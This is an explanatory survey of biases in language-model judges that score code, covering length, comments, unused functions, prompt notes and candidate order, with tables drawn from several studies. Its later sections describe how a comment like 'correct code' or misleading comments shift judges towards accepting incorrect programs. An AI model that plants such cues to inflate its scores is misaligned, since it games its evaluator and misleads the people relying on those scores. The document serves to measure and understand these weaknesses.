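# Biases of language-model judges when they score code, and what those biases do in training

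## How language models score code and when a preference is a bias

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of work, in this case code, by giving it a number, labeling it "correct" or "incorrect", or choosing between two candidates. Software teams use these judges to rank coding models, pick one patch (a proposed change to existing code) out of several, and train other models. In training, the judge scores the outputs of the model being trained, called the policy, and the scores help determine which outputs the policy will produce more often.

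Researchers have found that these verdicts change with properties of code that seem irrelevant. The best studied are the code's length, its comments and docstrings (short descriptions at the head of a function), how familiar its names and idioms are, whether the judge's own model wrote it, and whether it comes first or second in a comparison. Some of these changes are errors, but others may be sound judgement, since docstrings help whoever has to maintain the program. We can call a preference a bias only if we know what the judge is supposed to measure.

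### Where tests fall short

A test runs code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. A good set of tests can show whether a program works without a language model's judgment, but tests are often missing or cover only part of the task. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes coding agents that use a judge to rank candidate patches before they are compiled or run, and to decide when to stop or hand the work to a human reviewer. Running code also requires a working environment for every candidate, which *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason to judge code without executing it.

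Tests also don't measure readability. A function with one-letter variable names passes the same tests as an identical function with descriptive ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, cites work on C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality had a correlation of 0.075, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Pass rates also have little room left to rise. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repository-level coding tasks, the leading system had reached 97.00% by September 2026. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, adds a code-quality rubric to its functional checks.

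### What goes in and what comes out

A judge works from a single prompt. Jiang and colleagues write this as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where J is the verdict, p is the programming task, r is the code being assessed, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ joins the three parts into one text.

In pointwise scoring, r is a single candidate. The judge usually writes out some reasoning, then gives a score, often from one to five, or just a verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a prompt in which the judge reads the task, works through the code's logic and edge cases, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". Pointwise scores let a developer compare thousands of candidates on one scale, if the judge applies the scale consistently.

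In pairwise comparison, r holds two candidates and J picks the better one. Jiang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both rule out ties and instruct the judge to write its own solution first, then compare the candidates against it. A pairwise verdict doesn't show how good either program is, so the winner may be the better of two broken programs. Because one program has to come first in the prompt, their order can also affect the verdict, which cannot happen when the judge sees one program at a time.

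Rubric scoring adds a list of criteria to the instruction, and it works with one candidate or two. Prometheus, a family of open judges, accepts any rubric the user supplies. RM-R1, a judge that compares pairs, writes a new rubric for each task.

A reward model returns a single number rather than text. It is typically a language model with an added layer, trained on examples to give better outputs higher numbers. AceCodeRM, a reward model for code, was trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs generated by GPT-4o. A user can quickly rewrite a judge's rubric, but a reward model of this kind has no rubric, so changing its preferences requires retraining. Unlike a judge that compares two programs in a single prompt, whose verdict can depend on their order, the reward models in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) give the same result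 whichever program comes first.

### One function in two versions

Suppose the task is to take a list of number ranges, merge those that overlap or share an endpoint, and return the result in ascending order. This ten-line Python function does it:

```python
def merge_ranges(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        overlaps = bool(merged) and start <= merged[-1][1]
        if overlaps:
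            last_start, last_end = merged[-1]
            merged[-1] = (last_start, max(last_end, end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

Here is the same function with a docstring, two comments and a helper that nothing calls:

```python
def total_length(ranges):
    return sum(end - start for start, end in ranges)


def merge_ranges(ranges):
    """Merge overlapping (start, end) pairs into a new sorted list.

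    Does not modify the input list.
    """
    merged = []  # create an empty list
    # After sorting, only the last merged range can overlap the next one.
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        overlaps = bool(merged) and start <= merged[-1][1]
        if overlaps:
            last_start, last_end = merged[-1]
            merged[-1] = (last_start, max(last_end, end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
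    return merged
```

Both versions of `merge_ranges` return the same result for every list of ranges. The additions are surface features, which are properties that can change without changing the code's behaviour. They should not affect a judge's verdict on whether the function is correct.

A judge might instead be asked how easy the code will be to maintain. The docstring helps because a colleague can learn from it that the function does not modify its input, without reading the body carefully. The comment about sorting explains why the loop checks only the last range, but the comment "create an empty list" just repeats the code beside it. The unused helper makes the code slightly harder to maintain, because someone will have to read it, work out why it is there and eventually delete it. A good judge of maintainability should therefore raise the score for the docstring and lower it for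 the helper, though no fact about the program determines by how much.

A rubric can partly settle in advance whether a preference is a bias. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a dataset of judge scores for aligning models with coding preferences, has readability principles that include "straightforward, brief comments and documentation". A judge that gives documented code a higher score under that rubric is following the rubric. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their judges different criteria, one of which contrasts concise code with unnecessarily long code. Under those criteria, an unused helper function should lower the score.

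A bias is a systematic change in the score that the criterion does not warrant. If a judge gives the original program a score of s(x) and the edited one a score of s(x′), and the criterion warrants a change of w, then the bias for that kind of edit is the average of s(x′) − s(x) − w over many programs. When the criterion is correctness and the edit preserves behaviour, w is zero, so any systematic shift is bias. For maintainability, w is usually nonzero, and estimating it requires human readers.

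The word "systematic" distinguishes bias from the run-to-run variation in judges' scores. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), an experiment on how edits to code change models' readability scores, reports that 9.37% to 14.58% of executions gave scores that varied on repetition. If one program loses a point after one edit, the drop could therefore be due to chance. To count as a bias, a shift has to persist across many programs and exceed the variation from scoring the same program repeatedly.

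### Three yardsticks

A judge's verdicts on correctness can be checked against an outside standard, the results of running tests on the code. But weak tests can pass incorrect code. Kadam recounts that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited a subset of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct submissions. A judge that disagrees with the tests is therefore sometimes right, though in a large sample with decent tests this should add more noise than systematic error.

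Human preference is the natural measure of readability and maintainability, but it is noisy. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports a correlation of around 0.5 between human annotators and the mean readability score. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* reports that up to a third of the evaluations in the available datasets contradict one another. Mittal and colleagues had annotators revisit 30 examples from each of their three settings. The annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's in 83.3% of code completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits. Because people disagree this much, even an excellent judge will disagree with individual people fairly often. It could still track the average of many people well, since an average varies less than one person's ratings.

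Researchers can check a judge for bias without new tests or new raters by editing code in a way that preserves its behaviour and comparing the scores of the two versions. Zhao and colleagues define robustness as giving the same verdict when the meaning of the code has not changed. A judge that calls every program correct would pass this check perfectly, so the check is of little use without some measure of accuracy. If the edit changes something the judge is supposed to score, equal scores are no longer the right standard, and one can at most require the score to move in the right direction. *Back to the Future* (2026) measures accuracy by comparing readability predictions with human ratings of 1,100 snippets, and separately checks whether the predictions fall when the researchers deliberately make Java and Python code harder to read.

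### How closely model scores follow human readability ratings

CoReEval, a benchmark by Ouédraogo and colleagues, is the largest direct comparison of model scores with human ratings. They took 656 snippets from three older datasets in which students or developers had rated readability on a five-point scale. Ten models scored each snippet from 0 to 20 under many prompts and sampling settings, producing more than 1.4 million evaluations. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. For Java, the team could also run a static model, a formula that computes readability from measurable features of the text, and its correlation was 0.31. Kadam cites the Java and Python figures as a sign that the evidence for model judges is weaker on quality than on correctness.

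The models were also too generous, placing 65.0% of snippets in the readable range, compared with 43.7% for human raters. Generosity alone would be a minor fault, since raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The near-zero correlations are more serious because they concern the ranking.

The correlation was no better for CUDA than for Python, although human raters called 30.8% of the CUDA snippets unreadable and only 1.7% of the Python ones. A narrow spread of ratings pushes any correlation towards zero, but the CUDA result means this is not a good explanation for the Python figure. The age and size of the models are a stronger reason for caution. Six of the ten had about seven billion parameters or fewer, and the rest were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024. The larger models tended to score closer to the human ratings. Mistral Large missed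 by 0.56 points on the five-point scale, and the weakest small model by 0.86. A current frontier model might well do better, but these pooled correlations do not show by how much.

CoReEval also shows that a judge's stated reasons can change greatly while its scores stay about as far from the human ones. Under the standard prompt, comments made up 23.9% of all mentions in the written justifications and naming 23.0%, against 9.9% for complexity and 7.7% for clarity. That prompt listed comments and naming among its criteria, so the judges were partly repeating it. When the prompt instead used criteria drawn from studies of developers, mentions of nesting rose from 12% to about 85% for ordinary Java code, but the average error across the whole benchmark rose slightly, from 0.983 to 0.996. To learn which features affect a score, one has to change those features in the code rather than rely on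 the judge's explanation.

### Correlation and controlled edits

If a judge gives higher scores to longer programs across a large collection, length itself may not be the cause, because longer programs may also handle more edge cases or come from stronger models. More data of the same kind cannot fully separate these explanations. A controlled edit can, at least in principle. If a program is lengthened without changing what it does and then scored again, any systematic difference in score comes from the edit.

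Controlled edits have two weaknesses. First, an edit can change more than the property it is meant to change. Moon and colleagues insert an unused function to make code look more complex, but they acknowledge that this also makes the code longer, so the effects of apparent complexity and length can't be separated. Second, edits can produce code unlike anything programmers write. A large effect from random 24-letter variable names shows that the judge is sensitive to names, but gives little idea of how often naming changes the outcome among ordinary candidates. Correlational evidence from real use is better suited to estimating that.

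### A stricter judge or a less able one

A judge of correctness can reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors, so accuracy should be reported separately for correct and incorrect programs. If a change to the prompt or the code causes a threshold shift, for example by making the judge say "correct" more often for good and bad programs alike, accuracy rises on correct programs and falls on incorrect ones. If the change causes a loss of discrimination, meaning that the judge gets worse at telling good programs from bad, accuracy can fall on both.

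Jin and Chen (2026) show both with data in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They paired correct and buggy versions of more than 700 programs and asked five models whether each version met the program's stated requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table converts their error rates into accuracies. HumanEval and QuixBugs are two of their three program sources.

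| Judge and benchmark | Prompt | Accuracy on correct code | Accuracy on buggy code | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, HumanEval | Verdict only | 64.1% | 93.3% | 78.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, HumanEval | Verdict and explanation | 68.9% | 85.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Verdict only | 73.8% | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Verdict and explanation | 41.5% | 100% | 70.8% |
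| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | Verdict only | 47.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | Verdict, explanation and fix | 22.5% | 70.0% | 46.3% |

Mistral's result is close to a pure threshold shift. Asking for an explanation made the model more lenient, so its accuracy rose on correct code and fell on buggy code, while the mean of the two hardly changed. Testing only correct programs would have shown an improvement.

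GPT-4o shifted much further, in the opposite direction. Under the prompt that also demanded a fix, its wrongful rejections on HumanEval rose from 43 to 120, while its wrongful acceptances fell from 4 to none. The mean accuracy also dropped, but this does not prove that the model had become worse at telling good code from bad. It already caught nearly all the bugs, so greater strictness could prevent very few wrongful acceptances but could cause many more wrongful rejections.

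Llama does seem to have become worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Its accuracy fell on both kinds, and it accepted 30.0% of the buggy programs but only 22.5% of the correct ones. QuixBugs has only 40 programs, so the exact size of that difference means little.

Graded scores make the distinction clearer than yes-or-no verdicts can. They let us count how often a correct program outscores a buggy one, and that count stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Similarly, a bias can change a ranking only if it affects some candidates' scores more than others'. A bonus for docstrings has no effect on the ranking when every candidate has one, but it can lift a worse program above a better one when only some do.

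### Four studies that recur

Much of the evidence on particular biases comes from four studies, which vary different things and define the right answer differently.

Moon and colleagues use controlled edits, with execution results as the yardstick. From a programming contest for beginners they took human submissions in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each language contributed 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, which makes 2,000 programs. The team stripped out all comments and then injected one of six cues at a time:

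- a comment claiming that an expert wrote the code
- a comment claiming that a beginner wrote it
- the words "correct code"
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random strings in place of the variable names
- a function that nothing calls

The cues don't change what the program does, so w is zero for all of them. Moon and colleagues call a cue a positive bias if it pushes the judge towards "correct" regardless of whether the program is correct, and a negative bias if it pushes the judge towards "incorrect", so both are threshold shifts. The judges were models from mid-2024 to early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 70- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

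CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, contains 5,352 pairs of one good and one bad response to the same problem. The problems come from recent programming contests, and strong models from early to mid 2025 wrote the responses. Unit tests or known outputs determined which response was good. The pairs cover writing code (2,103), repairing code (2,409) and writing tests (840). Each of 26 judge models saw every pair twice, once in each order. The judges include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, open reasoning models such as Qwen3, and models trained specifically as judges. The newest judges are about a year and a half old. The benchmark measures accuracy and the effect of order well, but it measures the effect of any single surface feature poorly because the two responses in a pair differ in many ways.

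Mittal and colleagues use human preference as the standard for evaluating judges. Their framework, TRACE, draws on roughly 500 real choices by developers in each of three settings: choosing between two completions in their editor, two chat answers to a coding question, or two edits of code they had highlighted. They tested thirteen judges on the same choices, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, four models trained as judges and two reward models. The newest judge, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

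To explain the disagreements, the team compiled a list of criteria for each setting, some from a model and some from human annotators, and had a model mark which candidate did better on each. They then fitted one regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's choices. If a criterion has more weight in the judge's regression than in the developers', the judge overvalues it by the developers' standard. The evidence is correlational and depends on a language model's marking of the criteria, but the code and the choices are real.

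Zhao and colleagues change only what the prompt tells the judge about the code. They attach a short note to each candidate in the CodeJudgeBench pairs, for example that one is a refined revision and the other the original draft, or that one came from the judge's own model family. They test eleven such notes, and candidate order is the twelfth bias on their list. The note under test always favours or singles out the first candidate, and the correct program comes first in one run and second in another. A note that simply makes the judge favour the first candidate will raise accuracy in one run and lower it in the other, much as a threshold shift does in pointwise scoring.

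The notes are claims, so the "verbosity" condition measures how judges respond to being told that an answer is long and detailed when its length has not changed. Two of the judges are small open models, Qwen3-4B from 2025 and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 2024, and the third is a proprietary model listed as "GPT" in the tables. Qwen3-4B, the general-purpose Qwen model, answered in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, so its accuracy figures cover less than half of the test.

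## Preference for longer code

Length can mean four things when a model judges code. The program itself may be longer, or the explanation around it may be, as when a chat assistant follows ten lines of code with a page of prose. A patch may change more of the existing code. The prompt may also describe an answer as long and detailed, whatever its actual length. Experiments on these four kinds of length have produced different results, some in opposite directions, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that judges score longer code higher.

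Language models already tend to write more code than a task needs, and a judge that favored length would reward that tendency. Kadam cites SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. Their code became more verbose in most runs, and explicit instructions about quality reduced the initial verbosity but did not slow its growth.

### Unused functions

Moon and colleagues padded programs with functions that were never called. They chose ten functions per language from accepted solutions to other contest problems, so the padding was competent code unrelated to the task. Their main experiment inserted one function at the top of each program, which lengthened the average Python program by more than half. The judges' accuracy changed by 3.1 percentage points on average, in no clear direction, compared with 15.3 points for comments that misdescribe the program.

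Although the effect has no overall direction, the judges differ consistently from one another. When correct programs contained one unused function, GPT-4o accepted fewer of them in all five languages, by 2.9 to 7.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more in all five, by 1.9 to 5.3 points. In Python, Gemini was the only one of the six judges that accepted more.

Moon and colleagues then increased the number of functions to eight, but only for Gemini 2.0 Flash in Python. They picked Gemini because its accuracy was the most evenly balanced between correct and incorrect code. Gemini already leaned towards padded code, so GPT-4o might have behaved differently. The last column of the table, calculated from their accuracies, measures how well the judge tells correct programs from incorrect ones.

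| Unused functions | Length of correct programs, relative to the original | Accuracy on correct code | Accuracy on incorrect code | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 63.5% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6% | 56.8% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 60.3% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 49.8% | 1.03 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2% | 44.9% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3% | 46.7% | 1.16 |

The quantity d′ comes from signal detection theory. Suppose the judge forms an overall impression of each program and says "correct" whenever that impression exceeds some threshold. Suppose also that its impressions of correct and incorrect programs follow two bell curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

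d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, F is the share of incorrect programs it accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Changing the judge's threshold moves H and F together and leaves d′ unchanged, while d′ falls if the judge gets worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

Without padding, Gemini accepted 79.7% of the correct programs and 36.5% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 1.18. With eight unused functions, it accepted 89.3% and 53.4%, which gives a d′ of 1.16. If d′ had not changed, lowering the threshold enough to accept 89.3% of the correct programs would have led Gemini to reject 47.2% of the incorrect ones. It actually rejected 46.7%, so nearly the whole change is a threshold shift. The variation in d′ across the rows in between means little, because with 200 programs of each kind, every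 d′ is uncertain by roughly 0.14.

A threshold shift still makes the judge's acceptances less reliable. Gemini was already lenient, and with padding it accepted another 16.9% of the incorrect programs but only another 9.7% of the correct ones. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the share of accepted programs that work would fall from 69% to 63%. But even with eight unused functions, which made the code more than five times as long, an incorrect program was much less likely to be accepted than a correct program with none (53.4% against 79.7%).

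The cause is less certain than the effect. Moon and colleagues link the trend to the length bias seen with ordinary text, but they acknowledge that their edit cannot separate length from apparent complexity. They also suggest that a single inserted function may make a judge doubt the code's coherence, which could cancel the benefit of length. Length may matter more than the number of functions. Going from one inserted function to two lengthened the programs by only 4% to 7%, because the functions were shorter, and did not make the judge more lenient overall. However, these differences are too small to be conclusive.

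Long outputs might also be harder to judge, whether or not judges prefer them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets into four groups by length and compared the accuracy of four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, across the groups. Accuracy generally fell with length in three datasets, but in another some judges did better on longer outputs. Gemini's nearly constant d′ suggests that unused functions did not make short contest programs much harder for it to judge.

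### Longer explanations

Mittal and colleagues report that in chat, judges prefer longer explanations of code while developers prefer shorter ones. They call this criterion "Code Explanation and Clarity", and it is one of eight across their three settings on which the judges as a group differ significantly from developers. Four judges gave it significantly more weight than developers did: GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Skywork Critic, a model trained as a judge. For GPT-5 the gap in the regression weights was 0.355. Other things being equal, a better mark on this criterion multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by a factor about 1.4 times as large for GPT-5 as for developers. The prompt told every judge not to let length influence the evaluation.

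However, the criterion rewards "clear, detailed explanations of code", so it mixes clarity with detail and doesn't measure length directly. If the judges simply preferred length, they would probably also undervalue conciseness. Each of the three settings had a conciseness criterion, and no judge weighted it significantly differently from the developers. With about 500 choices per setting, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The evidence points more to a preference for thorough explanation than to one for length itself.

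The choice of examples probably matters too. Mittal and colleagues kept chat requests that resembled edits or repairs and removed those that mainly asked for an explanation. The developers in the study wanted working code, and a long explanation gave them more to read before they could use it. A student who asked how the code works might agree with the judges.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about code repositories, compares scores from a panel of model judges with those from a human panel. The model judges gave lower scores overall, and the gap was largest for short answers. Their average was 4.85 points below the human average for answers under 100 words, and 1.16 points below for answers of 100 to 300 words. Across all answers, the model score minus the human score had a correlation of 0.179 with length. That correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but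 length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the difference.

For general chat, the most recent judges show almost no relation between length and verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert human preferences, and correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. The largest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. The correlation was 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0018 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0007 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three released in February or March 2026.

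This measure does not hold quality fixed, so even a fair judge might show some positive correlation. Values this close to zero make a strong length bias unlikely unless opposing tendencies cancel out. Norman and colleagues used a single pairwise rubric and measured chat answers rather than programs. Their result is a good reason not to assume that the length bias reported for chat judges in 2023 persists in current models, but it does not show how the same models would treat a program with eight unused functions.

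### Larger patches and rubric items on scope

A patch changes an existing codebase, so extra length causes problems that it wouldn't in a contest program. Somebody has to review every changed line, and changes unrelated to the task can break things that used to work. Many reviewers therefore want a patch to do only what the task asks.

The clearest experiment on padded patches is Faros AI's *The effort halo*. Faros sells analytics to software teams, and its product relies on the judge it tested, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the judge is hard to fool. For each task, one model explores the repository and writes a weighted checklist of requirements. A second model then scores each patch against the checklist, from 0 to 1, without knowing which model wrote the patch.

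Faros took 149 Python patches that had failed their tests and had a frontier model add about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each. It then checked mechanically that the broken logic had not changed. The average score fell by 0.05. The same experiment lowered scores by 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript and by 0.03 for Go, and larger additions caused larger drops. When Faros rescored unchanged patches as a control, their scores stayed almost the same. Faros treats differences below about 0.07 as ties when it compares models, and it equates 0.07 with roughly ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

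Marks fell most on rubric items about scope, which measure whether the patch stays within the task. The total is a weighted average of the marks on the rubric, so one item can move it noticeably. For example, if a scope item carries a tenth of the weight and the judge cuts its mark from 1 to 0.5, the total falls by 0.05 if the other marks stay the same.

Under such a rubric, a padded patch scores lower because the additions go beyond the task without fixing anything, not because the judge is biased against length. The experiment shows that a rubric can discourage padding, but it doesn't show that the judge would penalize padding without the scope items. Rescoring the same patches with those items removed would test this, but Faros doesn't report doing so. Faros also padded only failed patches, and useful logging added to a working patch might be scored differently.

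The judges' instructions explain much of why Faros found the opposite trend to Moon and colleagues as the padding grew. Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash only whether a contest program was correct, and nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to penalise extra code. The Faros judge had a checklist that gave it such a reason. The judges, the code and the kind of padding also differed, so the instructions may not be the whole explanation.

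Faros AI also found that models whose failed patches scored higher than expected used more logging (a correlation of 0.71) and more error handling (0.54), touched more files (0.36), and wrote more helper functions (0.32). But adding logging lowered the score, so the logging correlation is misleading. Logging also appeared in only about 3% of the real failed patches and error handling in about 10%, too rarely to explain a preference seen across nearly all of them.

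Revision size has shown no such correlation in another setting. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) had four judges, from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, score successive attempts at contest problems. The size of a revision predicted neither how much the judges rated the program as improved nor the program's actual verdict, which did not depend on a model judge. A judge biased toward large changes should have reported improvement where there was none. The result could also mean that judges are largely insensitive to the effort that goes into refining a program. They did respond to broken code, since every judge's score fell further for a broken program than for an edit that preserved behaviour.

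### Describing an answer as detailed

In Zhao and colleagues' verbosity condition, the note described the first candidate as "an extended, highly detailed response" and the second as "a concise, to-the-point response", whatever their actual length. The table gives accuracy on the code-writing task with and without the note.

| Judge | First answer correct, no note | First answer correct, note | Second answer correct, no note | Second answer correct, note |
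|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.5% | 57.6% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 61.0% | 30.4% | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT | 80.0% | 70.0% | not reported | not reported |

The note made Qwen3-4B less likely to choose the answer described as detailed. Its accuracy fell when that answer was correct and rose when it was wrong. Averaged over the two placements, it chose the first answer 46% of the time without the note and 39% with it. The effect went in the same direction for code repair and for writing tests, where it was largest. These figures cover only the minority of inputs on which Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict, and those inputs may have differed between conditions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered nearly every time, and its shift was much larger, from 58% to 29%. GPT's accuracy also fell, but without the reverse placement one can't tell whether it avoided the detailed answer or judged less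 well.

The apparent bias against verbosity did not hold for another note, which said that the first answer provided "detailed step-by-step reasoning" and the second only a final conclusion. Both Qwen models moved towards the first answer, with Qwen3-4B choosing it 52% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B 71%. Both notes call the first answer detailed, so the difference may come from how they describe the second. "Concise" and "to-the-point" are compliments, while a conclusion without reasoning sounds incomplete. The judges seem to have favoured the answer with the more flattering description, and the experiment can't separate dislike of a long answer from attraction to a concise one.

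The result is compatible with Gemini's leniency towards padded programs, because a judge could avoid answers that are described as long and still be biased towards code that is actually long. Predicting how a judge will score long code therefore requires testing it on long code.

### When length is a merit

Some programs are longer because they do more. The `merge_ranges` function shown earlier assumes that each range lists its smaller endpoint first. Given the single range (5, 1), it returns (5, 1) instead of (1, 5). One extra line before the sorting step could put the endpoints in order. If the task allows reversed ranges, that line fixes a bug that a test can detect, and a judge of correctness should prefer the longer version. If the task guarantees ordered endpoints, the line doesn't change the output for any valid input and should earn no extra credit for correctness.

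Error handling can make code longer and look more careful without making it better. For example, a wrapper that catches every exception and returns an empty list can hide a failure from the person who needs to fix it. People also disagree about how much error handling a program needs. In one edit that Mittal and colleagues show, the developer chose the version with less error handling and the judge chose the more robust one. Across the edits, however, no judge gave robustness a significantly different weight than the developers did.

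Deducting points for every additional line of code would penalise useful lines as well as padding. A test for length bias has to distinguish the two. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, propose a way to do this for general reward models. They create one set of answers with the same content at different lengths, by adding filler or cutting repetition, and another with different content at about the same length, for example by removing a fact. By their rules, preferring a longer answer is acceptable if its content is better and suggests length bias if its content is the same or worse.

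The researchers' main measure is the preference flip. Suppose a reward model scores answer A above answer B. They rewrite one answer at a different length, with the same content, and have the model score the pair again. If B now scores higher, length alone has reversed the preference. They repeat this with several rewritten versions and call a pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip.

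The first set is easier to check for code, because tests can confirm that a rewritten program behaves as before. The hard part is changing the length and little else. A fair test would keep the comments, names and number of functions fixed, and lengthen a program by splitting compact expressions into several statements. It would use several lengths and both correct and incorrect programs, so that a shift in the judge's threshold is not mistaken for better judgement. If the judge uses a rubric, the test would score each program with and without the scope items. For the second set, it would compare programs of equal length, only one of which handles a real edge case, to check that the judge still rewards handling it.

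Edits that change a program's length but not its result can still change how readable it is. A one-line call to `sum` and a four-line loop return the same total for a list, but most Python programmers would find the call easier to read. If the judge is scoring readability, only the part of its preference that exceeds human readers' preference would count as bias.

The test also needs a baseline for how often a judge changes its preference at random. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B the same code-writing pairs twice, with no note attached, its two verdicts agreed 58.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for GPT. About four in ten of Qwen's preferences would therefore flip even if the code's length stayed the same.

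## Comments, docstrings and claims made inside the code

A model judge's input includes the comments in the code. Some comments describe a step or explain a decision, while others contain assurances about the code's quality or describe it incorrectly. Inserting comments changes both the amount of commenting and its content, and the large effects found so far come from the content.

Moon and colleagues provide most of the evidence on content, since four of their six cues are comments inserted into programs that otherwise have none. They put the words "correct code" and the comments about the program's author at the top of the program.

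The table shows the accuracy of two judges on Python programs. The last column gives the average absolute change over all six judges, all five languages, and both correct and incorrect programs. The first two averages are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Inserted comment | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, incorrect code | Llama 3.1 70B, correct code | Llama 3.1 70B, incorrect code | Average change (points) |
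|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 83.5% | |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 83.3% | 58.1% | 16.2 |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 83.5% | 1.7 |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 84.9% | 5.6 |
| Wrong description | 60.5% | 82.5% | 24.5% | 93.0% | 15.3 |

The experiment has no condition with accurate, neutral comments, so it can't show how much of each change comes from simply having a comment. The expert comments had a tiny effect, which suggests that the presence of a comment accounts for little of the change.

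### Claims that the code is correct

The shortest comment, "correct code", had the largest average effect. Placed at the top of a program, it lowered the judges' threshold for accepting code: every judge accepted more correct programs and more incorrect ones, in all five languages. In Python, d′, which measures how well a judge tells correct programs from incorrect ones, rose from 1.36 to 1.44 for GPT-4o and from 0.95 to 1.17 for Llama 3.1 70B. With 200 programs of each kind, either increase could be due to chance.

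Such a shift can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on where its threshold started. Under the assumptions behind d′, balanced accuracy (the mean of a judge's accuracy on correct code and on incorrect code) is highest when those two accuracies are equal. GPT-4o was already lenient, and the claim moved its two accuracies further apart. Llama 3.1 70B was so strict that it rejected half of the correct programs. The claim made it too lenient, but by less than it had been too strict.

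| Judge (Python) | Balanced accuracy, no comment | Balanced accuracy, "correct code" | Incorrect programs accepted, no comment | Incorrect programs accepted, "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 71.6% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 74.1% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 69.5% | 7.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 70.7% | 16.5% | 41.9% |
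| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 59.1% | 5.3% | 28.2% |

In Python, balanced accuracy fell for the two lenient judges and rose for the four strict ones. The pattern is less consistent in the other languages. GPT-4o lost accuracy in all five and both Llama models gained in all five, while Gemini and Claude each gained in some and lost in others.

The claim does harm despite the gains. Two words unrelated to the programs' quality led Llama 3.1 70B to accept two and a half times as many incorrect programs. In a pool with equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, the share of its accepted programs that work would fall from 75% to 67%. The claim also distorts the ranking when only some programs contain it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 28.2% of the incorrect programs with the claim, but 12.0% of the correct programs without it.

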